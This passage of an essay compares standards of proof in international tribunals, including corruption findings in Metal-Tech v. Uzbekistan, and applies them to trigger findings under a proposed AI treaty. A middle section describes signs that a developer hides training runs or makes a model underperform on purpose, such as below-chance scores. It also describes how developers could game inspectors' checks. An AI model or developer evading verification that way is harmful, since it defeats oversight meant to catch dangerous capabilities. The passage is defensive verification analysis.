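Metal-Tech said the three consultants did what lobbyists in Washington do every day. The arbitrators replied that lawful lobbyists would not have needed secret contracts and offshore companies. Metal-Tech's chairman testified that the consultants had traded in molybdenum and were being compensated for lost business, but later said that only Sultanov had traded in it. Former heads of the two state-controlled companies, the only companies in the country's molybdenum industry, knew of no such trade.

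### A request the company could not answer

Uzbekistan argued that the suspicious payments obliged Metal-Tech to prove its innocence, or at least that a balance of probabilities was enough. Metal-Tech wanted clear and convincing evidence "or more". The arbitrators adopted neither position. They did not shift the burden of proof, and they used their own power to request evidence.

In February 2012 the arbitrators asked for the contracts, invoices and a list of payments. In April they asked what each payment was for, who had done the work and when. Metal-Tech produced about 20 documents, but most concerned work done after the venture was running, and one letter was about a different project.

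The arbitrators did not accept the company's explanation that it had left many records in Uzbekistan and had rarely used email in the early years. The contracts required the consultants to report to Metal-Tech in Israel, and the company had kept faxes about rhenium, another metal. The company also said that potential witnesses were afraid of Uzbekistan, but the three whom the arbitrators most wanted to hear from lived elsewhere.

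The arbitrators inferred that Metal-Tech had no evidence of services because the consultants had performed none, or at least no legitimate ones while the venture was being set up. They did not think the company was hiding anything, as the usual adverse inference assumes, and later praised its chairman's cooperation. Missing records support an inference like theirs only if honest work would have left some, and years of work for $3.5 million almost certainly would have.

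Uzbekistan did have a witness to corruption, Mikhailov, who testified that Metal-Tech had agreed in 1998 to pay about $3 million for guarantees that would protect its investment. But he was in an Uzbek prison, hoped that testifying would shorten his sentence, and had mentioned no such agreement in two earlier statements. The arbitrators sensibly refused to rely on him for any disputed fact, although they noted where he corroborated other evidence.

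The arbitrators asked whether the evidence established corruption with "reasonable certainty", and concluded that it did for the payments to Chijenok and Sultanov. They did not define the phrase, but they probably required more than a balance of probabilities, because they called corruption "the only conclusion that can be drawn" in Chijenok's case and called the motive inescapable in Sultanov's. They did not find that any money had reached the prime minister. Under Uzbek law, it was enough that Metal-Tech had paid his brother, Sultanov, to use the family connection.

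The treaty protected only investments made in accordance with local law, so the arbitrators had no jurisdiction and never decided whether Uzbekistan had treated Metal-Tech unfairly. They also refused to hear Uzbekistan's counterclaims and made each side pay its own costs, because bribery involves the official as well as the person who pays. This was a small penalty for Uzbekistan, which had escaped the whole claim. Khvalei reports that no official was prosecuted in this case or in World Duty Free.

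### A fraud that arbitrators missed

In 2010 a small company called Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID) agreed to build a gas-processing plant in Nigeria. P&ID never built the plant, and Nigeria never supplied the gas. Arbitrators in London awarded P&ID $6.6 billion in 2017 for lost profits, and with interest the sum had passed $11 billion by October 2023.

That month, the English High Court upheld Nigeria's challenge in *Nigeria v. P&ID*. It found that P&ID had bribed a senior lawyer in Nigeria's petroleum ministry and continued to pay her during the arbitration to keep the bribery secret. It also found that P&ID had knowingly relied on false evidence about how the contract came about, and had obtained and used Nigeria's confidential legal documents.

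The arbitrators had not considered bribery because Nigeria had not alleged it. Nigeria later uncovered payments, partly from bank records that American courts helped it obtain. The judge, Robin Knowles, asked whether the arbitrators should have intervened more when Nigeria's lawyers were plainly failing to get instructions and to challenge important evidence.

The Metal-Tech arbitrators did intervene, but only after the company's chairman had disclosed the payments. If he had said nothing, they might have missed the corruption too. A tribunal that waits for a party to raise suspicions of corruption depends on that party being competent and honest, and P&ID had been paying one of the people who could have raised them.

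### Are warning signs proof?

One view is that warning signs are only a reason to ask questions. IISD's *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2018) describes them as indicators that help build circumstantial evidence, not as conditions for finding corruption. Many honest companies use offshore accounts, and some consultants are overpaid. Metal-Tech warned that arbitrators who accept allegations of illegality too readily could discourage foreign investment that benefits many countries.

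Others reply that direct proof hardly ever exists, so enough unexplained signs must count as proof. But Wolters Kluwer's *Proving Corruption in Arbitration* notes that it is "by no means certain" what level of persuasion or how many inferences a tribunal needs. Other tribunals have reached different results on their own facts. *International Public Policy, Corruption and Investor to State Arbitration* (Kago, Milej and colleagues, 2020) discusses a later case against Uzbekistan in which the arbitrators did not consider fraud established and rejected several objections to their jurisdiction.

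The case of Metal-Tech's fourth consultant, Ibragimov, shows why warning signs alone are not enough to establish corruption. He received $900,000, much of it through foreign companies, under a contract that did not specify his services. A checklist of warning signs would have flagged him almost as readily as the others. But minutes showed him representing Metal-Tech at early meetings, he had run the joint venture for two years, and the company had publicly disclosed his contract. Uzbekistan did not allege that he had ties to officials. The arbitrators still had doubts, but they found no violation in his case.

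The same signs led to different findings because the arbitrators checked the explanations. Unexplained signs can amount to proof, as those about Chijenok and Sultanov did, but only after the accused has had a fair chance to explain them. This rule disadvantages honest companies with poor records, which may be unable to explain a payment made 12 years earlier.

### When signs add up

The arithmetic used earlier for independent witnesses also applies to warning signs. If one in ten consultancy deals involves a hidden bribe, a sign that is three times as common in corrupt deals as in honest ones raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Four independent signs of the same strength together raise it to 90% (odds of 81 to 9).

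However, signs that come from a single decision should count as one sign. Most of Metal-Tech's payments to the three consultants went to a Swiss company. That company had no physical presence in Switzerland, and 45% of it belonged to a British Virgin Islands company that seemed to have only a mailing address. Someone using a checklist might count four signs, but all of them follow from the choice to use offshore companies. If people who make that choice for tax reasons usually set up the same structure, the probability should stay near 25%.

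A consultant's family ties are much more independent of the payment route, since many people with powerful relatives have ordinary bank accounts. Other signs partly overlap. An unqualified consultant is likely to leave few records of useful work, so the two signs together are weaker evidence than multiplying their separate strengths would suggest.

The same calculation should include evidence of innocence. If the four independent signs have raised the probability of corruption to 90%, and the company then produces records of real work that are nine times more common in honest deals than in corrupt ones, the odds of corruption fall from 81:9 to 9:9, or 50%.

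Long checklists can also mislead. If a list contains 40 signs and each appears in one honest deal in ten, an honest deal will show four of them on average. An investigator who reports those four but not the 36 that were absent can make almost any honest deal look corrupt.

Lists of warning signs can still be useful as reminders of what to check. The arbitrators cited one from the English judge Lord Woolf's 2008 report on the arms company BAE Systems. Metal-Tech objected that such lists were written after the events in dispute. The arbitrators answered that the lists only collect factors that anyone with common sense would consider.

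### Signs of hidden training or understated capability

A developer that is secretly training a model, or making one look weaker than it is, would also leave traces. Inspectors would need to test the innocent explanation for each trace.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time missing from the logs | Idle or broken chips, or a logging fault | Compare electricity use and repair records |
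| Large payments to an unknown cloud company | Ordinary outsourcing | Inspect that company's records of what it ran |
| Much weaker results on dangerous tasks than on similar harmless ones | Safety training makes the model refuse | Test a version without that training, in a secure facility |
| Scores well below random guessing | A wrong answer key or a formatting fault | Check the key and reword the questions |

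Missing computing time is especially informative because inspectors can calculate what it could have achieved. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, but the developer's logs cover only 4.5 million. At 40% of full speed, the missing 2.7 million chip-hours could perform

2.7 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

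nearly four times the limit on training runs in the MIRI draft treaty. This shows that the developer had the means to break the limit, not that it did. If the electricity meter shows that the chips were busy and the developer cannot explain what they were doing, the case becomes much stronger.

A very low score can also be a warning sign. On a test of 200 questions with four possible answers each, a model that guesses should get about 50 right. The chance of getting 30 or fewer by guessing is less than 1 in 1,000. If the test is sound, a model that scores this low probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. The score would not show whether the developer had trained it to do so.

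Missing records counted against Metal-Tech because its contracts required reports. An AI agreement could create the same expectation by requiring developers to keep logs of all large computing jobs and the results of every dangerous-capability test. The developer would then have to explain any gap, and inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had destroyed a file. Inspectors should ask about specific gaps soon after finding them, while the developer can still check what happened.

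Developers could game a published list of warning signs. A developer could spread its orders among several companies if it knew inspectors looked for large chip purchases, or record a secret training run as ordinary customer traffic if it knew they compared power use with logs. Inspectors should therefore vary their checks, keep some confidential, and compare the developer's records with those of people who have no reason to help it, such as the electricity supplier. They should also never treat the absence of these signs as proof that nothing is hidden.

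A rival government could also fake warning signs, for example by setting up a shell company that appears to buy chips for a foreign developer or by leaking forged test results. A single sign that outsiders could fake should lead to at most a request for records. To justify a halt based on signs, the decision-maker should have corroboration that includes at least one unexplained sign a rival could not have planted.

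## How the standards compare, and one AI trigger finding tested against them

International tribunals have required anything from a plausible claim to near certainty, depending on what they were deciding. The table compares one decision from each of the eight sets of proceedings.

| Decision | Fact to prove | Who had to prove it | Standard | Consequence | Reversible? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
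| The Gambia v. Myanmar (ICJ, 2026) | Myanmar committed genocide | The Gambia | Fully conclusive evidence | Duty to repair the harm; lasting stigma | Hardly; no appeal | 7 years |
| Report on Douma (OPCW, 2023) | Who dropped the gas cylinders | The investigators | Reasonable grounds to believe | Public blame; member states may act | Yes, by a new report | Nearly 5 years after the attack |
| Al-Bashir genocide warrant (ICC, 2010) | Al-Bashir was responsible for genocide | The Prosecutor | Reasonable grounds to believe | Arrest and detention | Yes, judges can reject the charge later | 2 years |
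| Interim order against Myanmar (ICJ, 2020) | Plausible rights were in urgent danger | The Gambia | Plausibility, plus a real and imminent risk | Temporary duties | Yes, it ends with the judgment | 73 days |
| Japan – Apples (WTO, 2003) | Japan's import rules lacked scientific support | The United States; Japan for its own defences | A prima facie case that Japan failed to rebut | Japan had to change its rules | Yes, with better evidence | About 18 months |
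| Whaling in the Antarctic (ICJ, 2014) | Japan's whaling was not for research | Australia in principle, but Japan had to explain its choices | Whether the programme was objectively reasonable | Japan had to revoke its permits | Yes, Japan began a new programme in 2015 | Nearly 4 years |
| Pulp Mills (ICJ, 2010) | The mill had polluted the river | Argentina | Not stated | The claim failed and the mill kept running | Yes, if new damage appeared | 4 years |
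| Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan (ICSID, 2013) | The company had obtained its investment corruptly | Uzbekistan | Reasonable certainty | The company lost its whole claim | Only on narrow grounds | Over 3 years |

### Patterns in the decisions

Standards were lowest where a decision was only a step toward another or was easy to undo. A plausible claim was enough for an order that Myanmar preserve evidence, but a finding of genocide required fully conclusive evidence. That finding is close to permanent. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that the judgment is final and neither side can appeal. The Court can revise a judgment only if a party discovers a decisive new fact.

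The standard can also depend on how a finding will be used. Opinio Juris' *The Standard of Proof in ICC Disciplinary Proceedings* (2026) explains that the ICC can punish a staff member only if each element of the misconduct is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Danya Chaikel had suggested that harassment cases require a lower standard. The article responds that the labour tribunal that hears ICC staff cases treats a harassment complaint and a misconduct investigation as separate matters, even when both concern the same events. An employer might therefore have enough evidence to uphold a complaint but not enough to punish the accused.

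Access to evidence probably affects the speed of a decision at least as much as the standard of proof does. The OPCW's investigators needed only reasonable grounds, yet their report on Douma took far longer than the WTO's apples case, where most of the evidence was public.

In the contested cases, the burden of proof usually stayed with the claimant, but tribunals expected whoever held the evidence to explain it. Japan had to justify its sample sizes, and Metal-Tech had to justify its payments. The consequences of a poor explanation varied. Metal-Tech lost its claim partly because records were missing, whereas Serbia suffered no visible disadvantage for withholding parts of its defence council's minutes.

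The ICJ went further in *Diallo* (2010), a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Bills notes that the Court did not place the burden of proof exclusively on either party. This makes sense because an authority that followed the proper procedure can usually produce the paperwork, while a former detainee can hardly prove that none exists. Similarly, an AI developer can easily show that it ran a required test, but an outsider would struggle to show that it did not.

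The wording of a standard often mattered less than how judges applied it. The judges in the Myanmar case agreed on the test for inferring intent but split nine to six. Zavala Achurra and Salas Kantor, in *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication*, argue that applying a standard often comes down to whose evidence the tribunal finds more persuasive. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has observed that international courts have always avoided a rigid rule on the amount of proof required.

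The wording of a test still matters when it determines whether a reasonable rival explanation can defeat a finding. Judges rejected the genocide charge against al-Bashir when they required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable conclusion, but accepted it on the same evidence when they required intent to be one reasonable conclusion.

### The two effects of gravity

Courts require more proof when an accusation is grave. Under the error-cost rule, however, a decision-maker needs less proof when missing a danger would be disastrous. A trigger finding could involve both a grave accusation and a grave danger, so the drafters of an AI agreement cannot simply copy the courts' standards.

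Bills attributes the courts' practice largely to their concern for the accused state. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* also emphasises the stigma of a genocide finding, but notes that the Court has not yet explained why such charges need such a high standard.

The Court has not applied the idea evenly either. When Ukraine accused Russia of breaching treaties on terrorist financing and racial discrimination, Russia argued that such grave charges required fully conclusive evidence. In 2024 the Court held that the terrorism charges were less grave than genocide, and it required only "convincing" evidence under both treaties. According to Bills, it had also required convincing evidence of torture in *Diallo*, but less for arbitrary detention. Torture is among the gravest violations of human rights, so the severity of the alleged harm alone cannot explain the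 Court's choices. Its strictest standard seems to depend more on how much a finding would stigmatize the state.

Grave acts are rare, and some writers give this as a different reason for demanding strong evidence of them. Rarity affects how much evidence a claim needs to reach the standard, but it is not a reason to raise the standard. Suppose the standard is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A claim with a 10% probability before the evidence is considered needs evidence that is 81 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a claim that starts at 1% needs evidence that is 891 times as likely. A tribunal that also raises the standard because the act is rare counts rarity twice.

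In the law on preventing environmental harm, gravity has the opposite effect. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, which cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used nearly the same formula for harm to areas outside any state's territory, such as the high seas. The ICJ's climate opinion took a similar approach.

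These texts govern how careful a state must be, which is separate from how convinced a court must be that the state was careless. The two requirements are compatible because an accuser can prove to a high standard that a small risk exists. For instance, evaluators might be 95% sure that a training run has at least a 5% chance of producing a dangerous model.

The error-cost formula, *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*), can account for both effects. The stigma of an accusation increases *W*, the harm from a wrong finding, while the size of the danger increases *M*, the harm from a missed one. The figures below are only illustrative.

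| Type of finding | *W* | *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor matter | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A grave accusation about the past | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| A grave danger, with nobody accused | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A grave danger and a grave accusation | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The ICJ usually decides genocide cases long after the killings, so wrongly rejecting a claim denies the victims justice but seldom allows the killings themselves. A tribunal that wrongly refused to halt AI training might allow the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent. The high standard for genocide is therefore a poor guide to a decision about future danger. Victims could fairly object that 10 units understates the harm of denying them justice. Raising it to 30 would lower the threshold for a grave accusation about the past from 90% to 75%.

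Scher and colleagues base their case for an AI agreement on how serious the danger is. They report that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and argue that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Such a danger is a reason to set a low standard for a trigger finding, but it isn't evidence that a particular model has met the trigger.

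### Is a trigger finding an accusation?

A trigger finding could be made without accusing anyone, much as a local council can close a beach because there are bacteria in the water. If an agreement allows developers to train models until one reaches a certain capability, a developer whose model reaches it has not broken any rule.

International courts already accept less proof in some cases where neither state is accused of wrongdoing, such as the ICJ's boundary disputes. The judges have to draw the line somewhere, even if both sides' evidence is poor. In the 2009 Black Sea case between Romania and Ukraine, they drew it between the lines the two countries had proposed. AI inspectors would have fewer chances to compromise, although they could limit how much more computation a developer may use rather than stop the run.

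Even if a finding blames no one, a mistaken halt could cost a developer billions of dollars and deprive its government of a technological lead. Investors and journalists may also treat the finding as a disgrace, whatever the agreement says. The standard of proof for a blameless finding should be lower than for an accusation, but it should still take these harms into account.

If the accuser also alleges concealment, for example that the developer hid test results from inspectors, that allegation should need at least clear and convincing evidence, because it is a charge of dishonesty that could lead to sanctions. The tribunal should decide it separately from whether the model meets the trigger. Suppose there is an 87% chance that the model meets the trigger and, if it does, a 70% chance that the developer concealed this. The probability of both is 0.87 × 0.7, or about 61%. If the tribunal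 required clear and convincing evidence of both together, it would reject the whole claim, and training would continue despite strong evidence of danger.

Accusers will rarely have direct proof of concealment. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in the case of Saúl Godínez, who disappeared in Honduras. It was prepared to treat the allegations as proved if the evidence established that the government carried out or at least tolerated an official practice of disappearances, and that Godínez's disappearance was linked to that practice. An accuser in an AI case could likewise show that a developer routinely left dangerous results out of its reports, and that the same staff had reported on the model in question.

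### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. The trigger is a model's ability to carry out a defined class of cyberattacks without human help. About one in ten earlier models of similar size had this ability, so inspectors start with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

The model then fails a safety evaluation by completing most of the test attacks. A model with the ability would almost always fail, while a model without it would fail one time in six, perhaps because of leaked questions or faulty marking. The failure is therefore six times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. The odds that it has the ability rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

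The inspectors ask for a retest and the developer refuses. Developers with something to hide refuse twice as often as others, who may simply want to protect trade secrets. The refusal therefore doubles the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%.

Finally, the inspectors use their powers to obtain access, and an independent laboratory repeats the evaluation with its own tasks. The model fails again. A model without the ability would fail this evaluation one time in five, so the result multiplies the odds by five, raising them to 60 to 9, a probability of 87%.

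The table uses the earlier harm figures of 150 units for a wrong halt and 100 for a missed trigger. The resulting thresholds are 5% for inspecting records, 38% for a 30-day suspension (if the harm has a 20% chance of becoming unavoidable in that time) and 60% for a long halt.

| Evidence so far | Probability | Most demanding standard met | Most intrusive step justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of similar models | 10% | None, since there is no evidence about this model | Inspecting records |
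| Failed evaluation | 40% | Plausibility, and arguably reasonable grounds to believe | A 30-day suspension and compulsory testing |
| Refused retest | 57% | Balance of probabilities | The same |
| Independent replication | 87% | Clear and convincing evidence | A long halt |

It is debatable whether a 40% probability amounts to reasonable grounds to believe, so an agreement that used this standard would need to settle the point.

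After the refused retest, the probability is 57%, which satisfies the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, but does not yet justify a long halt. Ordering one would do 0.43 × 150, or about 64, units of harm on average, compared with 0.57 × 100, or 57, for not ordering it. A tribunal that applied the civil standard automatically would order the halt and so make the more harmful choice.

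After the replication, the same comparison gives about 20 units for halting and 87 for not halting. The evidence would still fall short of both proof beyond reasonable doubt and fully conclusive evidence. One more independent replication of equal strength would raise the probability to 97%.

#### When the tests share a flaw

The final figure assumes that the two evaluations are independent. They would not be if both sets of testers had adapted their tasks from the same published collection and the model had seen that collection in training.

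Suppose a shared flaw causes a quarter of the first evaluation's false alarms, and the second evaluation always repeats those. After a false alarm, the chance of another is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 0.2. The replication therefore multiplies the odds by only 2.5, which raises the probability to 77%.

| Share of false alarms due to the common flaw | Strength of the replication | Final probability |
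|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 87% |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 77% |
| Half | 1.7 | 69% |
| All | 1 | 57% |

If the common flaw causes half the false alarms, the evidence no longer meets the clear and convincing standard. On these harm figures, though, a halt is still justified unless the flaw causes more than about 86% of the false alarms.

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by searching the training data for the test tasks. Bills describes evidence as robust when new information is unlikely to change the conclusion. Until someone does this search, a probability of 87% does not rest on robust evidence, because an afternoon of searching might undermine both evaluations.

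#### Disputing the other numbers

A developer might object that only 2% of comparable models have the ability. The same three pieces of evidence would then give a probability of 55%. A nervous government that started at 30% would reach 96%. The two could apply the same standard to the same evidence and still disagree about the halt, as the judges in the Myanmar case disagreed about genocide. The parties should therefore agree in advance on how inspectors choose the starting probability, for instance from a shared record of earlier test results.

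The strength of a refusal as evidence is also open to dispute, but the agreement's rules can increase it. Honest developers have less reason to refuse if inspectors test on the developers' own machines and protect their secrets. If only 5% of honest developers then refused, compared with 40% of those with something to hide, a refusal would multiply the odds by eight instead of two. After the failed evaluation, it would raise the probability from 40% to 84%.

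### Are courts the right model?

Some governments may prefer licensing to litigation. An earlier draft by the International Law Commission would have required states to authorise hazardous activities in advance, along with any major change that might make a safe activity hazardous. Further training of an existing model could count as such a change. A developer applying for a licence would have to produce the evidence, which is sensible because the developer holds most of it. The regulator could refuse the licence without proving that the model would cause harm.

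Licensing changes the result whenever the evidence is unclear. A licensing body that refused approval above a 5% probability would stop the model in the example at the start. A tribunal that required 60% would let training continue through the failed evaluation and the refused retest, unless training was temporarily suspended. The choice between licensing and a tribunal may therefore matter more than the choice between neighbouring standards of proof.

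But licensing could replace litigation only for models that developers declare. If a developer trains a model in secret, someone still has to prove it. National governments would probably issue many of the licences, and some would be lenient towards their own companies. Other states would need a way to challenge a licence, and a tribunal would have to decide how closely to review it.

Another objection is that rival states could abuse a low standard. Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A wrongful 30-day suspension of the leading American developers would use up about a seventh of that lead, and three in a row would use up nearly half. Governments that are behind would have a reason to make accusations, and those ahead would have a reason to reject any agreement with such a low standard.

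The agreement should penalise forged evidence and deliberate omissions rather than every failed accusation. When the evidence supports a 40% probability, six out of ten accusations will be wrong even if every accuser is honest. The agreement could also require new evidence for a second complaint about the same model, and have neutral inspectors screen complaints before a suspension begins. These rules would not stop a determined government, but they would make each attempt harder.

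A high standard creates the opposite danger, that proof may arrive too late. Suppose the independent replication takes 60 days and, if the model meets the trigger, the chance that the harm becomes unavoidable is 20% in each 30-day period. Over 60 days, that chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the probability that the model meets the trigger is 57%, letting training continue would do about 21 units of harm on average (0.57 × 36). A 60-day suspension would do about 11 (0.43 × 24.7), assuming the 150 units of harm from a wrong halt build up evenly over a year.

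Suspending training while the laboratory works is therefore better than ordering a long halt at once or doing nothing. A suspension answers much of the objection, provided it ends on time and inspectors learn of the danger early enough. It doesn't help if a developer has already published the model's weights.

The most fundamental objection is that governments may never let judges decide whether a trigger has been met. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, leaves findings of non-compliance to a board of 35 governments. Under its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the board can act if inspectors cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, even if it does not find that anyone did. The inspected state therefore bears much of the risk of uncertainty.

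Political decisions can be slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, about three years after an opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site. Members can also vote according to their alliances. The MIRI draft gives control to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power lies, and that having few decision-makers keeps the agreement flexible.

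Governments have a reasonable claim to decide how bad a wrong halt or a missed trigger would be, because that is a political question. The error-cost formula separates it from the technical question of how likely the model is to meet the trigger. Inspectors could estimate that probability, while governments set the threshold. Governments should set it before any case arises, because once they know whose model is at stake, they will be tempted to choose the threshold that suits them.

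Published reasons would let other governments see what evidence a vetoing state had rejected, though they would not override the veto. A state could also leave the agreement after a finding went against it. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal on four months' notice, partly because governments that feel trapped are more likely to break an agreement. Under such a clause, a trigger finding might bind an unwilling state for only four months, even if the evidence were overwhelming.
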